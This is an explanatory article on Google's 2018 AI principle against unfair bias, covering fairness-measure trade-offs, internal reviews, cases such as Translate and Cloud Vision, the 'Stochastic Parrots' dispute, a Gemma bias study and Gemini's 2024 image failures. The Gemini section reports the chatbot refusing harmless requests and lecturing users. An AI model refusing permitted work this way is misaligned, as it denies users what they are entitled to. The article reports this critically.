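# Google's 2018 AI principle to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias

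## What the 2018 principle said and how Google first applied it

"Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" was the second of seven objectives in the AI Principles, which Google published in June 2018 to state how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. Google never defined unfair bias exactly. In practice the term covers any systematic difference that someone considers unjust in how a system treats or depicts groups of people, such as a face recognition program that fails more often on dark skin, or a lending program that rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group. Google kept the 2018 wording until February 2025, when it rewrote the AI Principles and retained only the words "avoid unfair bias", inside a longer bullet point.

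### Origin

The AI Principles followed staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI tools to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June, managers told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles on 7 June. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) traces the work back to an ethical charter that the company began in 2017, so the protest may have hastened the principles more than it caused them.

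Pichai's post listed seven objectives for AI, such as being socially beneficial, safe and accountable, and said Google would "assess" its projects in view of them. A second list named four applications that Google would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights law. (Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges in 2025.) Avoiding unfair bias was one of the objectives, so Google had not ruled out biased systems outright, but would weigh bias alongside the other six objectives. Pichai nonetheless called all seven "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", so it is fair to judge the principle's wording as a concrete standard.

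### The wording

The first of the three sentences under the principle's heading is "AI algorithms and datasets can reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases." A system reflects a bias when it repeats a pattern from its training data, the text or images from which it learns. It reinforces the bias when it makes the pattern stronger. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) describes an experiment that used a deliberately skewed set of cooking pictures, in which women were 33% more likely to appear. The trained systems became 68% more likely to predict that the cook was a woman, even when the picture showed a balding man. A system might reduce bias by treating people more evenly than the clerks and managers it replaces.

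The heading is narrower than this sentence. Google committed to avoid creating unfair bias, which would mean adding bias that was not in the data, and to avoid reinforcing it. Google did not commit to reducing bias, and it left open whether a system that merely repeats an existing pattern breaks the principle.

Google then acknowledged that telling fair from unfair biases "is not always simple" and that the distinction varies across cultures and societies. Its products are used in most of the world, so a photo label or search suggestion could be unremarkable in one country and insulting in another. Google named nobody to decide whose standard applies.

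The commitment is in the principle's last sentence, "We will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people". The word "seek" commits Google only to trying. In *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018), a Bloomberg columnist complained of "lawyerly hedging and vague commitments" and asked who would decide whether Google had met them. But the word "impacts" makes the commitment stricter, because it concerns what happens to people, so a team that meant no harm can still fall short.

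In *Google* (2018), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected that "bias" is a generic term open to many readings, some of which fall outside human rights law, and that "discrimination" would be better. But the looser word has some merit. A translation program that always translates "doctor" as masculine discriminates against nobody in particular, and a lawyer might find no legal claim in it, yet Google treated this as a violation to correct.

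Google then listed the sensitive characteristics that most concerned it: race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. The list opens with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and it does not mention age or caste. A lender could hardly lend without considering income, so Google cannot have meant that every difference based on these characteristics is wrong. How the principle applies therefore depends on which differences are unjust.

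That question is easier to answer if we separate error, justified difference and unfair bias. A speech program that gets one word in twenty wrong for every speaker makes errors but isn't biased against anyone. A clinic that tests more children than adults for a disease that mostly affects children treats the two groups differently for a good reason. Unfair bias is a difference between groups that nothing about the people in them justifies. It can be a higher error rate for one group, but it can also occur when every output is correct, as the translation case below shows. Definitions in the field still combine these categories. For example, Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, counts "unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" outcomes as algorithmic bias.

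### Why fairness needs a choice of measure

Even if everybody agreed that a lending program must treat two ethnic groups equally, an engineer would still have to choose which measures to equalize, because in general they cannot all be equal at once.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 20 would default, and in group B, 50 would. The share who would default is the group's base rate. A program predicts who would default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. The program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, catching 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flagging 20% of the people who would repay.

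| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Defaulters refused (80%) | 16 | 40 |
| Good payers refused (20%) | 16 | 10 |
| Refusals that were right | 16 of 32 (50%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Although the error rates match, half of the people refused in group A would have paid the money back, compared with a fifth of those refused in group B. The program's prediction is therefore less reliable for group A when it refuses someone.

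Changing the program so that it wrongly flags only 4 good payers in group A, while still catching 16 defaulters, would fix that. Then 16 of its 20 refusals in group A would be right, which is 80%, the same as in group B. But good payers in group A would have a 5% chance of being wrongly refused, while those in group B would still have a 20% chance. A good payer in group B would be four times as likely to be wrongly refused, and could fairly call that bias.

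A cleverer design can't remove the conflict. If *p* is the base rate, *t* is the share of defaulters the program catches and *f* is the share of good payers it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *p*, this share must differ between them, unless *f* is zero (the program never flags a good payer) or *t* is zero (it never catches a defaulter).

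Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for programs that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. They set out three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group who are given a 30% risk turn out positive. Second, people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who turn out negative should also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by a human loan officer.

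Their leading example was COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of being arrested again. Critics had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Both sides were right about the numbers but used different measures.

One partial way around the theorem is to keep the scores calibrated and equalize error rates only in the decisions people make from them. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that this works on the COMPAS data. The method helps a judge or banker who sees the score, but not a person who learns only that they were refused, because refusals are still less reliable in one group when error rates are equal and base rates differ.

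Legal scholars and philosophers also disagree about which measure matters most. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argued for comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, with a difference being a reason to suspect unfairness but not proof of it. The first lending program looks suspect by that test, with 16 wrongful refusals to 4 missed defaulters in group A and 10 to 10 in group B. The repaired program passes, with 4 to 4 in group A and 10 to 10 in group B, even though it is the one with unequal error rates.

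Google's own researchers knew about this conflict. *Measuring Fairness*, a May 2020 interactive essay from the company's People and AI Research (PAIR) group, explains it using an invented disease that is more common in children than in adults. The essay advises picking the notion of fairness that suits the use. That is sensible, but because the choice fell to whoever carried out the review, two Google teams could make opposite choices and each cite the 2018 principle.

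### The AI Principles review

Google described its internal review procedure in its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Any employee could request an AI Principles review of a new product, research paper, partnership or other idea. A central team also looked through the pipeline of research projects and customer deals and selected risky ones for review, even if no one had requested it. The team included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time.

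The reviewers then went through the AI Principles one by one and looked for precedents among earlier cases. If they saw a problem, they could consult experts on how to reduce it, and the product team changed its plans accordingly. The central team decided how to proceed in ordinary cases. Hard cases, especially those that could affect several products, went to a senior council of Google executives, who could order large changes or stop the project. The council's decision could become a case study for later reviews.

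In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate the same expression with different feelings. This is one of the few known decisions that depended on the principle's remark about cultures. Reuters reported it in an investigation that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

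Everyone in this chain worked for Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found much to praise in the AI Principles on the day they came out, but it warned in *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) that without independent review the public would have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". Google said in its 2020 report that it had reviewed hundreds of AI projects since the previous report, and it described three. Three cases chosen by the company don't show how often a review changed or stopped anything.

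### Four early cases

Google Translate is a clear example of how a system can be biased even when each answer is correct. The program learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and gave one answer per query. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can be correctly translated as either "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor". The unfairness came from the program's tendency, across many queries, to choose the masculine for words like "doctor" and "strong" and the feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

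Google's remedy was to show both a feminine and a masculine translation. Engineers built one system to detect gender-neutral queries and another to translate them into both forms, and they added a check on the results before users saw them. The feature covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Google stressed in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* that it had worked "not by suppressing results but rather by showing multiple valid results". The method suits cases where a short list can include every valid answer, and even here Google was still looking for a way to handle non-binary gender.

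In February 2020, Google changed Cloud Vision, a service that lets outside developers label the contents of images, to return the label "person" instead of "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reported Google's reasoning that a person's gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels therefore conflicted with "Principle #2".

The same article cited a study that supported the worry. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had tested systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Clarifai and others. The systems correctly classified men and women who were not transgender more than 95% of the time, but they labelled trans men as women 38% of the time. They had no label for people without a gender identity, so they misclassified all of them. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, the lead author, welcomed Google's change.

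One developer accused Google of putting political correctness ahead of product quality, The Next Web noted. Removing the labels involved a real trade-off. On the study's figures, a gender label would be right for the great majority of people and wrong, sometimes hurtfully, for a small minority. Google gave up the correct labels to prevent the wrong ones. Developers also lost labels they had used for harmless purposes, or to count how often women appeared in a set of pictures. The 2018 wording does not settle whether that trade-off was fair. Google's stated reason would count against the labels even if they were nearly always right.

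Google took a third approach with Face Match, a feature of the Nest Hub Max home display, which it tested and adjusted before release. The device recognizes members of a household by their faces and shows each person their own calendar and settings. Google acknowledged in its 2020 report that facial recognition often works less well for women and people of color, and wrote that the model went through several rounds of testing for gender and skin tone bias. It gave no error rates for any group, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was at first or how much of it remained.

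The case also exposed a conflict between the bias principle and the privacy principle. A company needs a varied collection of faces to test whether a system fails more often on some of them, but protecting privacy means collecting as little data as possible. Google named this conflict among the hardest parts of putting the AI Principles into practice. It left Face Match off by default and, after set-up, had the device match faces without sending images to Google. This protects the household's privacy but removes the company's most direct way of noticing that the feature keeps failing for someone with dark skin.

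Google gave up business because of the principle in the lending project. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The following month, according to Reuters' report in Euronews, an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal. They concluded that a program that learned from past lending risked repeating past discrimination against people of color and other marginalized groups. The committee also adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers had better ways to combat unfair bias.

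According to Google's own account, the refusal was part of a longer series of decisions. Staff had flagged credit as a risk since 2017. In 2019 a committee that reviews Google Cloud's products decided that a creditworthiness product could have a "disparate impact" (when a rule that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group) and could conflict with the principle. The committee confirmed this in mid-2020. A separate committee for customer deals then declined "many" of the proposals that reached it, though possibly not all, before the general pause took effect. Google says this deals committee consists of four senior executives who must all agree, while Reuters reported about 20 members. The two accounts agree on the outcome and the reason for it.

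This refusal is the best evidence that the principle could constrain Google, but it was a limited remedy. Google avoided choosing between the measures in the example above and kept its technology from contributing to a possible wrong. The refusal did nothing for borrowers, though, because banks continued to judge them by other means. Google itself hoped that AI would one day widen access to credit.

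### Evidence from outside Google

Nearly everything known about these four cases comes from Google, through its progress reports, a spokesperson's email, and interviews with its executives in the Reuters story. The company chose which cases to describe. Cloud Vision is the exception, because anyone can upload a picture and see the result.

Within weeks of the change to the gender labels, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril published *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (2020) for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions. He reported that the service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun" and, in a similar picture with a light-skinned hand, an "electronic device". Google apologized and adjusted how confident the software must be before it returns such a label. It also said its own investigation had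 found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", in effect describing the fault as an error more than a bias. It could be both, since a program can make the same mistake with all skin tones but make it more often with some. The single pair of pictures shows that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

A later test was harder to explain that way. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, ran cartoon figures through the service and found that in most cases adding a dark overlay to the skin was enough for it to label a figure as an animal. Because only the skin tone changed, the test was close to a controlled experiment, though it was small and used drawings. A Google director called the result unacceptable, cited the principle, and said that the work of fighting unfair bias "is never complete".

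He also recalled that in 2015 Google Photos had labelled Black people "gorillas". Google's fix was to stop returning that label, even for gorillas. In a newspaper account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, two former employees later blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data. Google was therefore already using label removal as a remedy before it had a principle to cite for it, and removing a label leaves the underlying model unchanged. Kayser-Bril could only list possible causes for the cartoon figures: too few Black people in the training pictures, prejudiced tagging by human labellers, or engineers who had not aimed for fairness. He wrote that finding out which was responsible would take an independent audit.

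## Reinforcing bias: the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In 2020, researchers at Google asked how bias passes from training text into a system, much as Kayser-Bril had asked about pictures. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the risks of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. By the end of February 2021, both Gebru and Mitchell had left the company.

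### How a language model reinforces bias

"Stochastic Parrots" connects earlier findings, starting with who writes on the web, and reports no new experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys found that 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Harassment narrows the group of writers further. The paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. People who move to smaller sites may then be missing from the data because crawlers are less likely to find pages with few links, such as older adults' blogs about age discrimination.

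Filtering removes more voices. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep the web pages that most resembled those Reddit users had linked to. Google trained a model with over a trillion parameters on a dataset that excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. That rule removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages by gay writers who use a word like "twink" about themselves. In the terms of the 2018 principle, such a filter comes closer to creating a bias than to reinforcing one, because the discarded pages were already on the web.

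"Stochastic Parrots" also warns of "value-lock", in which a model keeps the attitudes of the period its text comes from. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and revised articles on older cases. A model trained before then would have learned the older coverage. The paper argues that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain often enough to keep up. This is less of a worry now that developers release new models several times a year, though each new model still learns from a great deal of old text.

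A trained model then repeats the associations it has learned. BERT, a Google language model, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. When people publish text from such a model, readers absorb the stereotype, and the text may become training data for the next model, which can make the bias stronger.

The weakest step in the argument is Bender and colleagues' claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They inferred this mostly from who writes online and what survives moderation and filtering, but a mostly male group of users isn't in itself evidence of misogyny. They also cited a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, but they had no comparable figure for the views of the public.

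The training datasets were too large to read and their makers had not recorded what was in them, so nobody could easily check them for bias. "Stochastic Parrots" called this problem "documentation debt". Testing the finished model is only a partial substitute. Testers have to decide in advance which groups to check, and most tests started from American categories such as race and gender. Automatic scoring programs can also be biased, and some rate a sentence as more toxic just because it mentions a marginalized group.

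"Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers choose what to put into a dataset instead of collecting everything and filtering out the worst. It advised them to budget for documentation from the start and gather only as much text as they could document. It also advised them to identify early the people a system might harm and to imagine, before building it, how it could fail. Following this advice would have meant holding back from the ever larger datasets that were producing the best results. The paper acknowledged that larger models might help some marginalized people, for example through better captions for deaf users, and suggested looking for other ways to get that benefit.

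The title "Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's claim that language models string words together without understanding them. That claim is hard to reconcile with later models that write working software and prove new theorems, but the paper's argument about bias doesn't depend on it.

### Google's stake in the paper

Google was already using BERT in its search engine. When it presented the system to journalists in October 2019, a reporter asked whether BERT would learn sexist language. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that the company wanted its machine learning to be "free of unfair forms of bias" and cited work by people like Mitchell and Gebru, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) reported that by early 2021 such models were involved in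 almost every English query on Google.

BERT helped Search interpret long queries but did not write answers for users. The risk of a model filling the web with prejudiced text was therefore less relevant to Search than another risk in the paper, that a biased model could skew which results people see. Users would find such a skew hard to notice.

In Gebru's annual review in October 2020, Dean suggested that she work with other teams on making language software "consistent with our AI Principles". She replied by telling him about the paper, and he wrote that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

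### From approval to departure

The authors submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*. They then sent it to an academic conference on fairness and technology. In the second half of November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

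On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the unnamed reviewers complained that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually", and claimed that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent back six pages the next day, asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

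Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she said she would leave after making sure her team was stable. The second went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab where her team worked. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", described the order to retract the paper, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text of the second email.

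Kacholia replied on 2 December, rejecting the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", citing parts of the second email as inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru announced that evening that Google had fired her.

### Resignation or firing

Dean gave Google's account the next day in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". He said the paper fell short of Google's standards because it ignored research on making large models more efficient and on reducing their bias. He also said the authors had given reviewers one day when Google required two weeks.

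"Firing" describes what happened to Gebru better than "resignation". She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google rejected her conditions, chose the date itself and cited her conduct as a reason to speed up her departure.

The complaint about notice is accurate but not very persuasive. Gebru's supporters published figures from Google's review system, reported by Vice, showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. Dean's criticism of the research is harder to dismiss entirely. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reports that the disputed draft had 128 references, including work on shrinking models and on measuring their bias. Measuring bias is not the same as reducing it, so Dean may have been right that the draft gave too little credit to attempted remedies. But missing references are normally a reason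 to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise this one. The conference's reviewers accepted it.

The paper may not have been the only cause. Some colleagues disliked Gebru's readiness to confront people, and one told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm". She and Mitchell had spent two years complaining about the treatment of women at Google. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why.

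### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had contributed to Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". It did not cite the paper as a reason. Mitchell's lawyers responded that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

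Both statements could be true, since an employee may break a security rule while collecting evidence of a real grievance. The public record doesn't show which documents Mitchell moved or how Google treats similar cases, and it contains no direct evidence that Google fired her over the paper.

The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and their employer had required some of them to remove their names. Bender (2021) later listed all seven in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, with Mitchell under her real name.

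### The response inside Google

MIT Technology Review reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within days. In the letter, which Heavy reproduced in *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*, they called the episode "unprecedented research censorship" and asked Google Research to support work that "honors the commitments made in Google's AI Principles".

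Pichai wrote to all staff on 9 December, apologizing that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and promising a review of how it had happened. Gebru saw no accountability in the memo, which she described as an apology for "how it played out" but not for what Google had done to her, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). A week later the Ethical AI team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its chain of command and offer to bring Gebru back at a higher level. The team also insisted that its research must be free to "contest the company's short-term interests", Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*.

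On 23 December, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the paper had met resistance while Google was tightening control over research generally. Under a "sensitive topics" policy, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects. Reuters found that these included studying Google's own services for bias. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had begun in June.

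In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, the kind YouTube uses, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from real challenges. A draft of that study had warned of "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results", according to Reuters. Google told its research staff that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That concern is plausible for a company of Google's size, but acting on it puts researchers who find bias in Search under the scrutiny of people whose job is to protect Google.

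Google announced its changes in February 2021. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had shown interest in the paper, took charge of the company's responsible AI teams. Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's exit was over and that he was sorry Google had not handled her departure "with more sensitivity". Progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Researchers would also get firmer guidance on Google's priorities, which meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics, a Google source told Simonite. This last change conflicted with the staff's request for more independent research.

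### Whether Google broke the 2018 principle

The signatories of the staff letter appealed to the AI Principles without setting out how Google had broken the one on bias. A full version of the charge would run as follows:

1. Google promised to avoid reinforcing unfair bias and to seek to avoid unjust impacts on people.
2. Language models trained on undocumented web text tend to reinforce unfair bias.
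3. Google used such a model in Search and was building larger ones.
4. A company can't avoid a bias it doesn't know about, so it needs researchers who can examine its models and report what they find.
5. Google tried to stop such a report, removed the two people who led the work, and placed studies of bias in its services under extra scrutiny.
6. Google therefore did not seek to avoid reinforcing unfair bias.

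The principle can be read as governing systems, not personnel or publication. Rejecting a paper or firing its author does not change how Search treats anyone. On this reading, only a biased product would breach the principle, and nobody has shown that the departures made a Google product more biased.

Google can also correct a bias without publishing anything about it. The Ethical AI team noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member raised the problem privately with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. By its own count, the company still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI after the departures.

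But the same example shows how much the work depended on particular people being willing to raise a problem. Someone who had watched Google remove both leaders of the team might well hesitate to raise one. Without publication, outsiders also can't check the reviewers' claim that Google had already engineered away the pitfalls the paper described.

The principle committed Google only to trying to avoid unfair bias, so the main evidence of whether it kept that promise is how hard it tried, including how it treats the people who look for bias. The episode supports the charge that Google weakened one of its own means of keeping the promise. This is a narrower charge than a strict breach, which would require proof that a system treated people unjustly. It rests mainly on the order to withdraw the paper and on the "sensitive topics" policy. Mitchell's dismissal is weaker evidence because Google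 gave a separate reason for it.

The complaint fits better under the sixth objective of 2018, in which Google committed itself to high standards of scientific excellence, including "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". Dean could appeal to the same commitment, since rigor permits a laboratory to reject a weak paper, and he wrote that Google aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals. A journal's referees are often anonymous too, but the author normally receives their comments in writing and can answer them. Gebru heard hers read aloud, and when she answered in writing, Kacholia repeated the order. That is hard to reconcile with open inquiry, whatever the quality of the draft.

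### A later test of a Google model

If the 2018 principle governs systems, testing them is a direct way to assess it. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested Gemma, a model whose weights Google released in 2024 while the 2018 wording was still in force.

Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people in the care of a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. He removed cases where the swap would make no sense, such as a history of mastectomy, which left 617 pairs. Four models, Gemma, Meta's Llama 3, and two from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, then summarized both versions of every description at six length settings. Rickman tested fairness by checking whether a summary stayed the same when only the gender changed. This avoids the problem of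 differing base rates in the lending example, because the man and the woman in each pair have identical needs.

Gemma's summaries differed by gender more than those of any other model:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
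| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a habit of opening the woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while the man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma mostly left out details about women rather than inventing illnesses for men. A search for made-up diagnoses found only 18 across all four models.

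The overall gaps in the use of health terms are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but a single vague summary could matter to the person it describes. Rickman warned that care workers who read such summaries might judge a woman's needs as less urgent than a man's. The study measured wording and did not follow anyone's care. It also used descriptions of 200 to 500 words from one area, and one size of one early Gemma model, so the result may not hold for longer records or Google's later models.

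Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. That is evidence against reading the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as a prediction that every large model will reproduce every bias, and it suggests that Google could have done better with the technology of the time. Rickman notes that other researchers have found more gender bias in Llama 3 on a different task, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a model will do well on others. The study also cannot show whether Gemma's behavior came from its training data or a later stage of development.

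*Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of how language models explain childhood obesity, describes growing evidence that leading commercial models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases in medicine. Rickman advised regulators who care about fairness to require bias measurement for models used in long-term care. The code for Rickman's study is public so that others can run the same test.

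## Creating bias: Gemini's images of people in 2024

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Unlike the bias in Gemma's summaries, these errors have a known cause. To avoid reinforcing an old bias, Google had introduced a new one through diversity tuning, which adjusts an image generator to show a range of people when the prompt does not say who should appear.

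### The launch and the pause

At the start of February 2024, Google let Gemini create images of people using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users had posted its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) also mentions racially diverse Vikings and female popes.

Gemini refused other requests. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column in The New York Times, says users reported that Gemini refused to produce images of groups specified as white, but not of groups specified as other races. Some users who asked for a Norman Rockwell image got a lecture on "harmful stereotypes" instead.

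Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He apologized for pictures that were "inaccurate or even offensive" but did not call them biased. In a memo to staff on 27 February, Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". Google began to restore the feature in late August with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users. A US executive order cited the original pictures in 2025.

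### How the tuning failed

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. If most of the pictures captioned "lawyer" show white men, the generator will usually draw a white man when someone asks for a lawyer. Recent models still show this pattern. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four of them for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, without mentioning race, and all four drew a white couple.

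Developers can widen the range of people in generated images by retraining the model, adding words to the user's prompt, or steering the model while it generates the image. Friedrich and colleagues built a deliberately simple version of steering that picks "male" or "female" with equal probability and steers the image toward that gender, whatever the prompt says. This works for "CEO", where either gender is fine, but fails for "pope", because every pope has been a man.

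Raghavan confirmed that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. He explained that its users live all over the world and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He did not describe the method. Many outsiders concluded that Gemini silently added words such as "diverse" to prompts before sending them to Imagen 2. Mitchell, writing in TIME that month, inferred that there was "likely a submodule" designed to show darker skin tones. Either guess would explain the pictures.

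A made-up example shows why such a rule fails so visibly. Suppose it changes each figure's ethnicity with probability one half, and a user asks for four portraits of people from a historically all-white group. The rule leaves all four figures unchanged with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, so the user gets at least one error about 94% of the time.

Weakening the rule doesn't help much. If it changes one figure in ten, the user still sees an error 34% of the time. To get below 5%, it could change only about one figure in 80, which would barely affect the pictures of lawyers. A rule like this needs a way to exclude the prompts it shouldn't change.

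The refusals were a separate fault. Raghavan wrote that over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

### The cost in accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. Google had switched off Gemini's images of people, so they tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion instead. They assembled 756 cases, each naming a historical event, a group of people who took part, and the races or genders present in that group. A language model identified the races or genders from Wikipedia, and two people who checked a sample of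 130 agreed with its answers more than 90% of the time.

Wan and colleagues asked for pictures of each group with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories. The results for DALL-E 3 on race were as follows:

| Instruction | Racial groups correctly shown or left out | Extra groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
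| Diversity phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diversity phrase, plus "think step by step" | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Diversity phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The last column converts the study's diversity measure into a number of groups. It shows how many more racial groups the average picture contained than had actually taken part.

Across both models and both traits, adding diversity phrases to prompts cut factual accuracy by about 11%. But DALL-E 3 was already wrong about a third of the racial groups without those phrases, so they made an existing problem worse. Some of the baseline error may have come from the software that classified the faces.

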